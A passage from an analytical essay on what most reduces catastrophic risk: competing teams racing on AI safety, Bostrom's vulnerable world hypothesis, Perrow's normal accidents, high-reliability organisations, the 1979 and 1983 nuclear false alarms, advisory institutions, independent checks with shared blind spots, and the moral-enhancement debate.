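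Every team in this model knows how likely a disaster is and chooses the best response to its rivals, so none of them makes a mistake. Making every team more capable by the same amount would change nothing, because only the differences between their scores decide who wins. One exceptional group could matter, though, since a team with a large enough lead can choose complete safety and still win, as long as no rival catches up.

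Later work complicates the finding about information. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that rivals compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

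Fudenberg and Koh favour openness more firmly. They let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, and find that this makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their result differs from that of *Racing to the precipice* largely because of timing. The teams in that paper choose their level of safety once, so knowing about a rival can only intensify competition. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting to each other, and each can restrain the other by threatening to race. Knowing more about a rival is useful when there is still time to react, so it may help during a research programme that lasts for years but not in its final weeks.

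### The best group and the worst

Barrett also classifies problems by whose effort decides the outcome. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short commentary in Resources on climate negotiations, gives an example of each type. An asteroid heading for Earth is a best-shot problem, because one successful effort is enough. The incentive to act would be so strong that one country would find it worthwhile to pay for everything, and the only real constraint would be whether engineers could stop the asteroid. Torres's argument fits this case well, because the world would want its smartest group working on the problem and would not need a treaty first.

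Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on the least careful or least able participant. The last case of endemic smallpox appeared in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease could have survived there no matter how well every other country had done. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and according to the commentary, the world probably could not have eradicated smallpox after that. Climate change is an aggregate-effort problem. Total emissions determine the damage, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others.

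Much of the danger from biotechnology is a weakest-link problem. A brilliant laboratory can design a vaccine that helps everyone, but its skill doesn't stop a virus from leaking out of another laboratory. The halt to research on mirror bacteria has the same weakness. In artificial intelligence, finding a method for making a powerful system safe could be a best-shot problem, since one team could find and publish it. Getting everyone to use the method when it slows their work is a weakest-link problem.

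Suppose ten groups each make one dangerous decision. Nine are excellent, with a fatal-error rate of 0.1%, and the tenth has a rate of 5%. The chance that all ten decisions are safe is 0.999^9 × 0.95, or about 94.1%. Making the nine excellent groups perfect raises it only to 95.0%. Halving the worst group's error rate raises it to about 96.6%, even though that group would still be 25 times as likely as any other to make a fatal error. If each group makes ten such decisions, the three chances fall to about 55%, 60% and 71%.

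This weakens the view that survival requires exceptional groups, but it does not prove that the worst group's problem is its incentives. The group might simply be incompetent. In that case it needs more ability, and the other nine have good reason to train it. Somalia after 1991, for example, had no working government, which is a lack of capacity rather than a conflict of interest. But the group might instead know how to be careful and choose not to be, because carelessness gets results sooner and everyone shares the risk. Training would then change little, and the other nine would have to inspect it, pay it to be careful, or shut it down.

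A group that is behind may be especially tempted to take risks. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states that compete over risky technologies, finds that a lagging state will wait to use such a technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. So a much less capable competitor may be less worrying than a hostile one that is nearly as capable as the leader.

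### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the general case for putting governance first. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than wise policy.

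Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something less than extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that many act from self-interest, while a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

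Bostrom describes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and out of billions of people some will. In "safe first strike", whichever state attacks first survives almost unharmed, so fear alone could push two states into war. In "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage for a small gain. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet. He specifies that the people involved in this last scenario would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. It is the only one of the four in which a false belief is essential to the problem.

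Bostrom therefore calls greater caution and more risk assessment "a weak and limited strategy". Caution by one state may not help much if others are tempted to strike first, and one careful person can do almost nothing about weapons that anybody can make. Improving people's motives also has limits. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, since the remaining half could still be more than enough.

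Bostrom concludes that a general protection against such technologies would need much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. He pictures the policing as a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to intervene. This would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. Surveillance would not deal with states tempted to attack each other, so he adds an institution that could, for example, order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors to verify it.

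Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he does not say whether the benefits of the remedies would outweigh their drawbacks. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad ideology could capture a world government, with no rival left to show a better way. The people running these institutions would form a decision-making group with more power than any group has ever had, and everyone would depend on their judgement. Strong governance might therefore make this group's intelligence extremely important, even if it mattered less how intelligent most other groups were.

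The physicist Michael Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but looks for a less drastic response that would keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) sets out a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Markets supply too little safety because it is roughly a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Nielsen considers making danger expensive, perhaps through a tax on risky AI similar to a carbon tax. A tax would give companies a reason to be careful without constant monitoring, but it would do little about people who want to cause harm or states that nobody can tax.

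The Cold War offers some evidence for Bostrom's view. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have reduced the risk substantially by giving up most of their weapons. But decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Many nuclear strategists think it helped that by the mid-1960s each side had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, especially on submarines. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Once striking first no longer offered an escape from retaliation, the incentive to do it weakened without leaders needing to become any wiser.

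### Different information and different interests

Yang and Sandberg, who regard the game-theoretic view as too narrow, reply that differences between people can be a resource. Their example is a school of fish, in which each fish senses food, temperature and predators only in the water around it and prefers a direction based on what it senses. Because neighbouring fish respond to one another's movements, the school combines this information and reacts to a much wider area than any one fish could. Yang and Sandberg therefore see conflicting goals as a problem of finding a mechanism that combines people's differences productively.

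But the fish differ mainly in what they know. They all do better if the school finds food and avoids predators, and a fish that wants to turn left because the water there is warmer loses little when the school turns right to escape a shark. The two states in the arms race have no hidden knowledge to combine, because they agree on every figure and differ over which of them should be superior. In *Racing to the precipice*, pooling what the teams know usually makes things worse. Yang and Sandberg come close to granting that pooling knowledge helps only when members share goals. They speak of "common goals" and report research finding that members of a diverse group need some commitment to the group's goals to work together.

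A better example comes from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources without central control. The users' interests conflict, because each gains by taking too much, yet some communities have kept their resources going. Yang and Sandberg suggest managing safety in the same way, though they admit that doing this worldwide is a challenge. Neighbours who share a resource can usually see who is cheating and expect to deal with one another for years. Both conditions are harder to arrange between rival states with secret laboratories.

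Another reply is that incentives are indeed the problem, but changing them takes ability. According to the climate commentary in Resources, a good treaty must attract wide participation, give countries a reason to comply and secure deep enough cuts. The commentary judges that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, failed at the first two. Canada had signed but was exceeding its limit by more than 30%, and the protocol gave it no incentive to comply. The commentary counts protecting the ozone layer among the world's successes, and says that such successes have to do with incentives and the ability of international institutions to change them.

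In the arms race, skill would help by improving inspection. A state gains 10 by building while its rival refrains, so a treaty must make cheaters lose more than 10 on average. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 20. If they catch nine in ten, a little over 11 is enough, and states are more likely to accept and enforce a milder penalty. Better inspection takes scientists who can design detectors and negotiators who can persuade states to allow them in. It also takes time, which may be short. Bostrom points out that people have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

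In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls a 1955 essay in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, asked whether humanity could survive technology. Von Neumann expected no general cure and hoped instead for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought these would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Able negotiators can do most when both sides prefer some agreement to racing. In the original arms race they do, because mutual restraint gives each state 80 and mutual building gives each 64. But if one state is sure that it would come out ahead even if both built, it expects an 80% chance of superiority, which is also worth 80, so it gains nothing by signing. Its rival could offer it something in return, such as trade or territory, if the two can agree on terms and each trusts the other to keep its word.

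## The case that organisational design matters more

The evening before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster rockets, advised against the launch. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The next morning a seal leaked and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The engineers understood the danger well enough but had no power to stop the launch.

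People who put organisational design first think many disasters resemble this one. They want organisations to have backup systems, checks by people who did not make the decision, rules for getting information to whoever needs it, time to decide, and somebody with the right to say no. They argue that people of ordinary ability with these arrangements can run a dangerous technology more safely than a brilliant team without them.

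### Accidents that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful about what design can achieve. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, which made sense given what they could see, and part of the core melted.

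Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traced some serious accidents to two properties of the systems in which they occur. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. *Tight coupling* means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving no time to pause or improvise before a fault spreads. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the teaching in another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow thought such a system would eventually have a serious accident however well people ran it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

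Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual remedy, makes a system more complex each time and may create a new kind of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. He also doubted that an organisation could both leave people on the spot free to work out what is happening, as complex systems require, and have everybody follow a central plan immediately, as tightly coupled systems require. He therefore recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power. In terms of the fatal-error formula, he wanted people to face fewer dangerous decisions because he did not trust them to make each one safe enough. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety engineering that draws heavily on the loss of the shuttle Columbia, accepts that the difficulties are real but calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them.

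### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with remarkably few serious accidents. In the 1980s they watched air traffic controllers and the crews of American aircraft carriers at work to find out how they managed it. In a 1987 article, the researchers quote an officer who compares a carrier to a busy airport shrunk to one short runway and run by 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aeroplane close up.

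They found that several people watch each landing and that even junior sailors can call it off. When events move quickly, authority passes from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem. Crews train constantly, and officers reward people who report their own mistakes. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with the group, retells the story of a sailor who lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. He reported it, the ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day his commander praised him at a ceremony.

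This research only partly supports the view that organisational design matters more than group ability. Weick and Roberts wrote in 1993 that a good flight-deck crew has a "collective mind", meaning that its members pay close attention to how their work fits with everyone else's. That is a capability of the group, and it resembles Yang and Sandberg's point that interaction matters more than members' skills. But routine and training produce it in very young people who are soon replaced, so it does not seem to depend on exceptional members.

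The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that failed. These organisations' successes also depend on a great deal of practice. Carrier crews handle thousands of landings and learn from mistakes that most of them survive, whereas a laboratory deciding whether to release a superintelligence would have no comparable experience. Air traffic controllers also keep planes miles apart, which loosens what Perrow calls coupling and usually gives them time to correct an error.

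### Nuclear weapons as a test

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a case where the two theories' predictions differed, and in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he chose American nuclear forces during the Cold War. The case seemed to favour the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to be careful, and had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a long series of close calls.

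Safeguards have contributed to some nuclear near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

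A more serious case involved the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which was used to detect Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with the station, they needed to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed, so in the 1960s a bomber circled nearby to check. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan argues that if one had, it might have destroyed the station too, which would have looked to commanders like the start of a Soviet attack. The bomber could then have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

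In a conference abstract also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be fully reliable. Redundant safety devices in a complex system often have hidden *common-mode failures*, in which one cause disables several devices at once. Tight coupling lets a failure spread quickly. And the members' own interests limit what they learn from accidents and near misses.

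Sagan writes that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" and that these organisations did better than anyone should have expected (quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). The dilemma is that a nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and never at any other time. Measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

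La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley researchers had described unusual organisations and had never promised that good design would prevent every accident. He had a point, and the absence of a catastrophe is also hard to interpret. A defender of the high-reliability school can say that people stopped every one of Sagan's close calls in time, as layers of protection are meant to ensure, but whether that defence is fair depends on what stopped the close calls.

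### The training tape, 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. UPI (2019) reports that alarms sounded at several other defence sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president.

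The missiles on the officers' screens came from a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack, which a technician had mistakenly put into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which publishes declassified records of the incident, attributes the false alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The officers could not have found the error by studying their screens more cleverly, because the tape was designed to look like a real attack.

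But they could compare the screens with data from the satellites that detect missile launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that after six minutes the satellite data had not confirmed an attack, and leaders decided not to retaliate. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD became confident no attack was under way eight minutes after the data first appeared.

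Officials in Washington knew even less than the officers in Colorado. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. In his account, the military assistant William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report the launch of some 250 missiles. Gates says that a second call raised the number to 2,200, and that Odom called again a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) dates these calls to another false alarm in June 1980. On either date, Brzezinski could not have checked the number himself, and he was about to pass it to a president who would have had only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

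Design deserves most of the credit for 1979, because the warning system had separate ways of detecting a missile and the tape affected only one of them. But luck also helped, because no coincidence seemed to confirm the tape and the two superpowers were not in the middle of a crisis. Sagan describes a similar mistake in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. A satellite happened to come over the horizon at the same moment, and the operators told NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida. They realised their mistake when there was no explosion.

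The organisation learned only part of the lesson from the 1979 false alarm. Engineers made sure that training tapes could not run on the main system, but the alarm of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the training-tape alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a memo to Brzezinski, Odom (1979) wrote that the defence secretary's explanation added very little but that Carter should have a chance to read it, "if only for the record".

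### The satellite alarm, 1983

In 1983, satellites in a new Soviet warning system caused a false alarm. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' signals. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computer there reported that a missile had left an American base and rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported four more missiles.

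Petrov's staff could not see a missile in the satellite's pictures, but this did not rule one out. Ground radar could not confirm whether there was a missile for several minutes, because a missile has to rise above the horizon before radar can detect it. Petrov had to report to his superiors before then, and he told them it was a false alarm. The radar later showed nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached the satellite at an angle that made the light look like a rocket's flame.

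Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, but admitted he had not been certain. He was an engineer who knew the equipment well, and he suspected that an officer with purely military training might have passed on the computer's report.

Petrov's is probably the best-known case in which one person's judgement seems to have mattered more than the system around him, but he could not launch anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have waited for more evidence before acting, which would make Petrov one check among several. Nobody can know what tired, frightened commanders would have done if their own duty officer had endorsed a report of five missiles.

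Petrov's best argument would also have failed in Colorado four years earlier. The training tape showed a massive attack, which is what planners expected a real one to look like, so an officer who reasoned as he did would have had grounds to believe it. The two escapes depended on different protections, and it is not clear that either would have worked in the other case.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that any explanation for the absence of unwanted nuclear explosions must include luck. He counts a good outcome as lucky if it did not result from anyone's control over events. Sometimes the good outcome happens because control failed, as when someone disobeys an order that would have led to disaster. He thinks officials and scholars who credit every escape to good management become overconfident about surviving the next crisis.

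A defender of redundancy could answer that engineers add layers because any one of them may fail, so it isn't just luck when the third layer works after two have failed. The number of layers that remained helps show how much luck was involved. In 1979, nobody had yet woken the president, and he would still have had to give an order. In New Jersey in 1962, operators discovered their error only after the predicted time of impact, so there was very little to keep the mistake from reaching people who might have acted on it.

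### How leaders get their advice

Governments usually have days or weeks to decide whether to start a confrontation, and large staffs to inform them, but they still often decide badly. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost calculates that since the Second World War, states have failed to achieve their goals in over half of the international crises they initiated. He argues that the rules governing how officials advise a leader explain much of the difference between good and bad decisions.

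He distinguishes these rules by whether officials can reach the leader and whether they can see and challenge one another's information. In *integrated* institutions, they can do both. In *siloed* institutions, diplomats, soldiers and spies report to the leader separately, so nobody corrects their mistakes. In *fragmented* institutions, the leader keeps officials at a distance, and they gradually stop gathering information they expect him to ignore.

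Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with the outcomes of crises. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed to achieve their main objectives. Mastro (2025) reviews Jost's book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* and considers the book's biggest statistical contribution to be the finding that institutional design predicts crisis decision-making better than whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship.

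The case studies show more directly what can go wrong. Before the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, several war games forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. India's defence advisers feared that India could not hold its new outposts on the Chinese border, but Prime Minister Nehru believed China was unlikely to retaliate. Somebody in each government had the relevant information, but Jost argues that the rules kept officials from conveying it effectively to the leader.

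Mao Zedong is a useful comparison because he led China under two different institutional arrangements. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) examines a feared invasion from Taiwan in 1962 and the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Mao consulted officials widely in 1962 and avoided serious miscalculation. By 1969 he distrusted the party's bureaucracy and had cut himself off from it, and he wrongly expected that ambushing Soviet troops would lead Moscow to ease tensions. His intelligence had presumably not declined much in seven years. But he was older, and the Cultural Revolution had thrown the country into turmoil, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of his institutions.

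The statistics have a similar weakness because leaders choose their own institutions. Jost finds that leaders tend to adopt integrated institutions only when they do not see well-informed officials as a political threat. A secure leader may also have less need to gamble on a foreign crisis, so security could explain both the good institutions and the good results.

Mastro also objects that officials may lack the information they need, that different departments may honestly interpret the same evidence differently, and that leaders may reject accurate advice because it conflicts with what they already believe. Mastro also thinks it is unclear which kind of bureaucracy can gather information fastest when a crisis leaves little time. This matters a great deal for nuclear alarms, because a council that needs an hour to debate each warning thoroughly would be too slow to be useful.

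Jost's measure of failure is also very different from extinction. His method would count a crisis as a success if a state achieved all its goals, even if it ran a high risk of nuclear war in the process.

### A better group or an independent check

A group with an error rate of 1% per decision can reduce it to 0.1% either by making a tenth as many errors or by adding an independent check that catches nine errors in ten. By the fatal-error formula, the group gains equally from either. The check looks easier to provide, because the checkers only have to notice most of the group's mistakes and need not be any better than the group at making the original decision.

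But they may have the same blind spots. They may have attended the same universities, use the same computer model or believe the same theory about the enemy. Let s be the share of the group's errors that the check can never catch for such reasons, and suppose it still catches nine in ten of the others. The fatal-error rate is then

1% × [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)]

| Share of errors in a shared blind spot (s) | Fatal-error rate with the check | Survival over 100 decisions |
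|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 76% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 58% |
| All | 1.00% | 37% |

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't solve this. If 20% of errors lie in a blind spot that everybody shares, a second check lowers the rate only from 0.28% to about 0.21%, and further checks can never bring it below 0.2%. Halving the group's own error rate and keeping a single check would lower it to 0.14%. In that case, greater ability helps more than a second check, provided that it removes the shared errors as well as the obvious ones. A brighter group with the same training might still miss the shared errors.

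People may also become less careful because they know that someone will check their work. Sagan warned in a 2004 article on nuclear security that extra guards may each leave the work to the others and that managers who feel safer may take more risks. If the group in this example relaxes and makes twice as many errors, its error rate with one check rises from 0.28% to 0.56%, and its chance of surviving 100 decisions falls to 57%.

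The most valuable check is one that fails for different reasons from the other checks. Two committees of similar experts may well make the same mistake, but satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that detect a missile in flight are unlikely to be wrong at the same time.

### Who designs and staffs the structure

Someone who thinks intelligence is the main constraint can reply that good structures need capable people to design and operate them. Engineers have to anticipate how a system might fail, and it can be very difficult to recognise that two apparently separate safeguards depend on the same thing. The Soviet warning system also needed a duty officer who understood it well enough to doubt its warnings.

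Research on advisers gives this reply only partial support. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) finds that advisers' dispositions systematically shape what states do, even after accounting for the leader's, so staffing matters. But a disposition, such as a readiness to use force, is different from intelligence. *Informing the Leader*, Robert Schub's study of 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises, finds that an adviser's post affected what information the leader received. Some advisers concentrated on an adversary's political attributes and others on its military ones, which are easier to assess. A president who relied on one department might therefore get an incomplete picture, however clever its staff were.

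To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the people while keeping the structure the same, and then do the reverse. If design matters more, a safety record should survive a change of staff but worsen when managers remove the checks. Aircraft carriers provide some evidence of this kind, since they remain fairly safe despite constant crew turnover. If ability matters more, more capable staff should greatly reduce errors under the existing rules, and new rules should help the existing staff little. An experiment could randomly assign teams of different ability to work with or without an independent reviewer, and also vary the reviewer's ability. It might show that review works well only when the reviewer is capable, in which case the question of which factor matters more would have no general answer.

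Even a leader who knew the results might not act on them, because integrated institutions give officials the information and standing to embarrass him or, in some countries, remove him. In Jost's account, leaders who fear this deliberately choose worse advice, and a more intelligent leader might see the threat sooner.

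## The case that greater ability can add to the danger

Intelligence helps people get what they want, whatever that is. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a Harvard-educated mathematician whose bombs killed three people, and greater intelligence would probably not have made him less dangerous. Institutions can also be very good at dangerous work, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. People who take this view therefore ask what a group is trying to do, and whether those affected by its decisions can stop it, before asking how capable it is. They fear that if groups become more capable before those first two questions are settled, a catastrophe may come sooner.

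### Faster science and slower morals

Much of this argument has taken place in a debate about cognitive enhancement, which means raising people's mental abilities by any method from education to genetic selection. Bostrom thinks enhancement could reduce many risks at once. In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (Bostrom, 2008), he imagined a cheap and completely safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1%. A person who took it would hardly notice the difference, but he estimated that if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up by about as much as it would from adding 100,000 scientists.

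The estimate assumes that scientists who think 1% better discover 1% more. It may be too low if some problems require ability above a certain level, and too high if money or laboratory time is the main limit on research. It also covers only how fast science would advance. Some of the extra research would go into vaccines, and some might go into making viruses deadlier.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu centred a 2008 article on this worry and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) explains their view that human moral instincts evolved in small societies whose members all knew one another and whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Technology now affects the whole planet, but people's concern for strangers has not kept up. Science keeps giving more people the means of mass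 killing, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to use those means. The worst result would be what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. They conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning more altruism and a stronger sense of justice. If education cannot provide enough of it, they want scientists to look for drugs or genetic methods that can.

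In this argument, the danger depends heavily on how many people have access to the means of destruction, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if able to. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.01%. If 10 million people have the means, the chance is about 63%, and halving the proportion of would-be destroyers lowers it to 39%. But if 100 million people have the means, the same halving lowers the chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%. To reduce the risk much, moral enhancement would therefore have to reach almost everyone, or arrive before the means had spread very far.

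In the best-known reply, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) disputed Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. They had cited a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007. Harris cited a passenger who helped to stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people, and the eradication of smallpox. Persson and Savulescu answered that chances to save so many lives are rare, because the lives must already be in danger, whereas most people with a car could drive into a crowd on any day. They added that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to cover every country, while people who released the virus at major airports could start an epidemic much faster.

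Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument about single individuals. But a would-be killer also has to get past police, guards and doctors. These people far outnumber killers, and enhancement would help them too. Killing is easier than saving lives, but that does not show which side would gain more from being cleverer.

Harris also thought Persson and Savulescu wanted to hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, and objected that people would meanwhile die of diseases that faster science could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that the proposal would threaten the development of moral enhancement as well. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting a delay, because nobody can develop moral enhancement without more science. They want researchers to pursue both, and to put some of the faster research towards moral enhancement.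 Neither side, then, wants to stop making people more intelligent.

They disagree more deeply about whether thinking better makes people behave better. Harris argues that prejudice usually includes false beliefs, which education and clearer reasoning can correct, and that societies have already greatly reduced racism this way. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but say that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They suspect that many people's opposition to racism hides a hostility to outsiders that returns when resources become scarce, and they cite the massacres in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) disputes an assumption behind the debate, arguing that nobody can aim at cognitive enhancement without also aiming at certain moral goods.

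The difference between understanding people and caring about them also affects Torres's argument. The 2010 experiment linked a group's intelligence to social perceptiveness, which is skill at reading other people's mental states. For Persson and Savulescu, altruism combines the ability to imagine what somebody else thinks and feels with the desire for that person to feel good rather than suffer. They cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's observation that backstabbing and social exclusion require mind-reading too. A group whose members read people well might therefore be as good at deceiving weapons inspectors as at cooperating with one another.

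Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* questions whether morals have fallen behind. It compares a nearly 60-fold rise in Western incomes since the year 1000 with a 40-fold fall in the English murder rate since 1300, from 24 to 0.6 per 100,000 people a year. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined, but reply that weapons are now so powerful that one outbreak could end all life. Murder rates are also a poor guide to how governments treat one another in a crisis.

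Moral enhancement, the proposed remedy, raises its own problem of power. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that it should be compulsory if safe and effective. Harris thinks people must remain free to do wrong, because otherwise doing right is no longer a choice. Persson and Savulescu answer that a thoroughly decent person who finds cruelty unthinkable is no less free. Even if they are right about freedom, somebody would have to run the programme. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work* (2014) points out that if people are as morally deficient as the argument for enhancement requires, the policies they design to improve everyone will share their deficiencies.

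### Malice and error

A 2018 Slate essay divides the danger from human beings into "agential terror", in which someone sets out to destroy, and "agential error", in which people destroy themselves by mistake. It concludes that enhancement would probably help more against error than against terror.

The essay's evidence about error is that people with higher IQs tend to be healthier and less likely to die early. One explanation is that they make fewer of the mistakes that lead to illness and accidents, both of which take advance effort to prevent. The essay acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Wealth and education may explain part of the link, and people get far more practice at avoiding car accidents than nuclear war.

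The effect of enhancement on malice is harder to predict. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that rising IQ scores helped reduce violence after the Second World War, because abstract reasoning lets people take someone else's point of view. If so, enhancement might make some extremists more moderate. But many dangerous people are already intelligent and well educated. According to the essay, environmental extremists who want humanity to disappear often have accurate beliefs about the damage people do to nature, so better information would not change their aims. Greater ability could help them find ways to kill more people.

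Whether enhancement lowers the total risk therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from error and how much from malice. Suppose enhancement halves the risk from error but doubles the risk from malice. If error makes up 80% of the danger and malice 20%, the total falls by a fifth. If the shares are reversed, the total rises by 70%. The two effects cancel out when malice makes up a third of the danger.

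Harris puts more weight on error. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots and that "just one could be too many". Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence and negligence are also dangerous, but say they concentrated on malice because they were arguing for moral enhancement. They argue that moral improvement is necessary but do not claim it would be enough.

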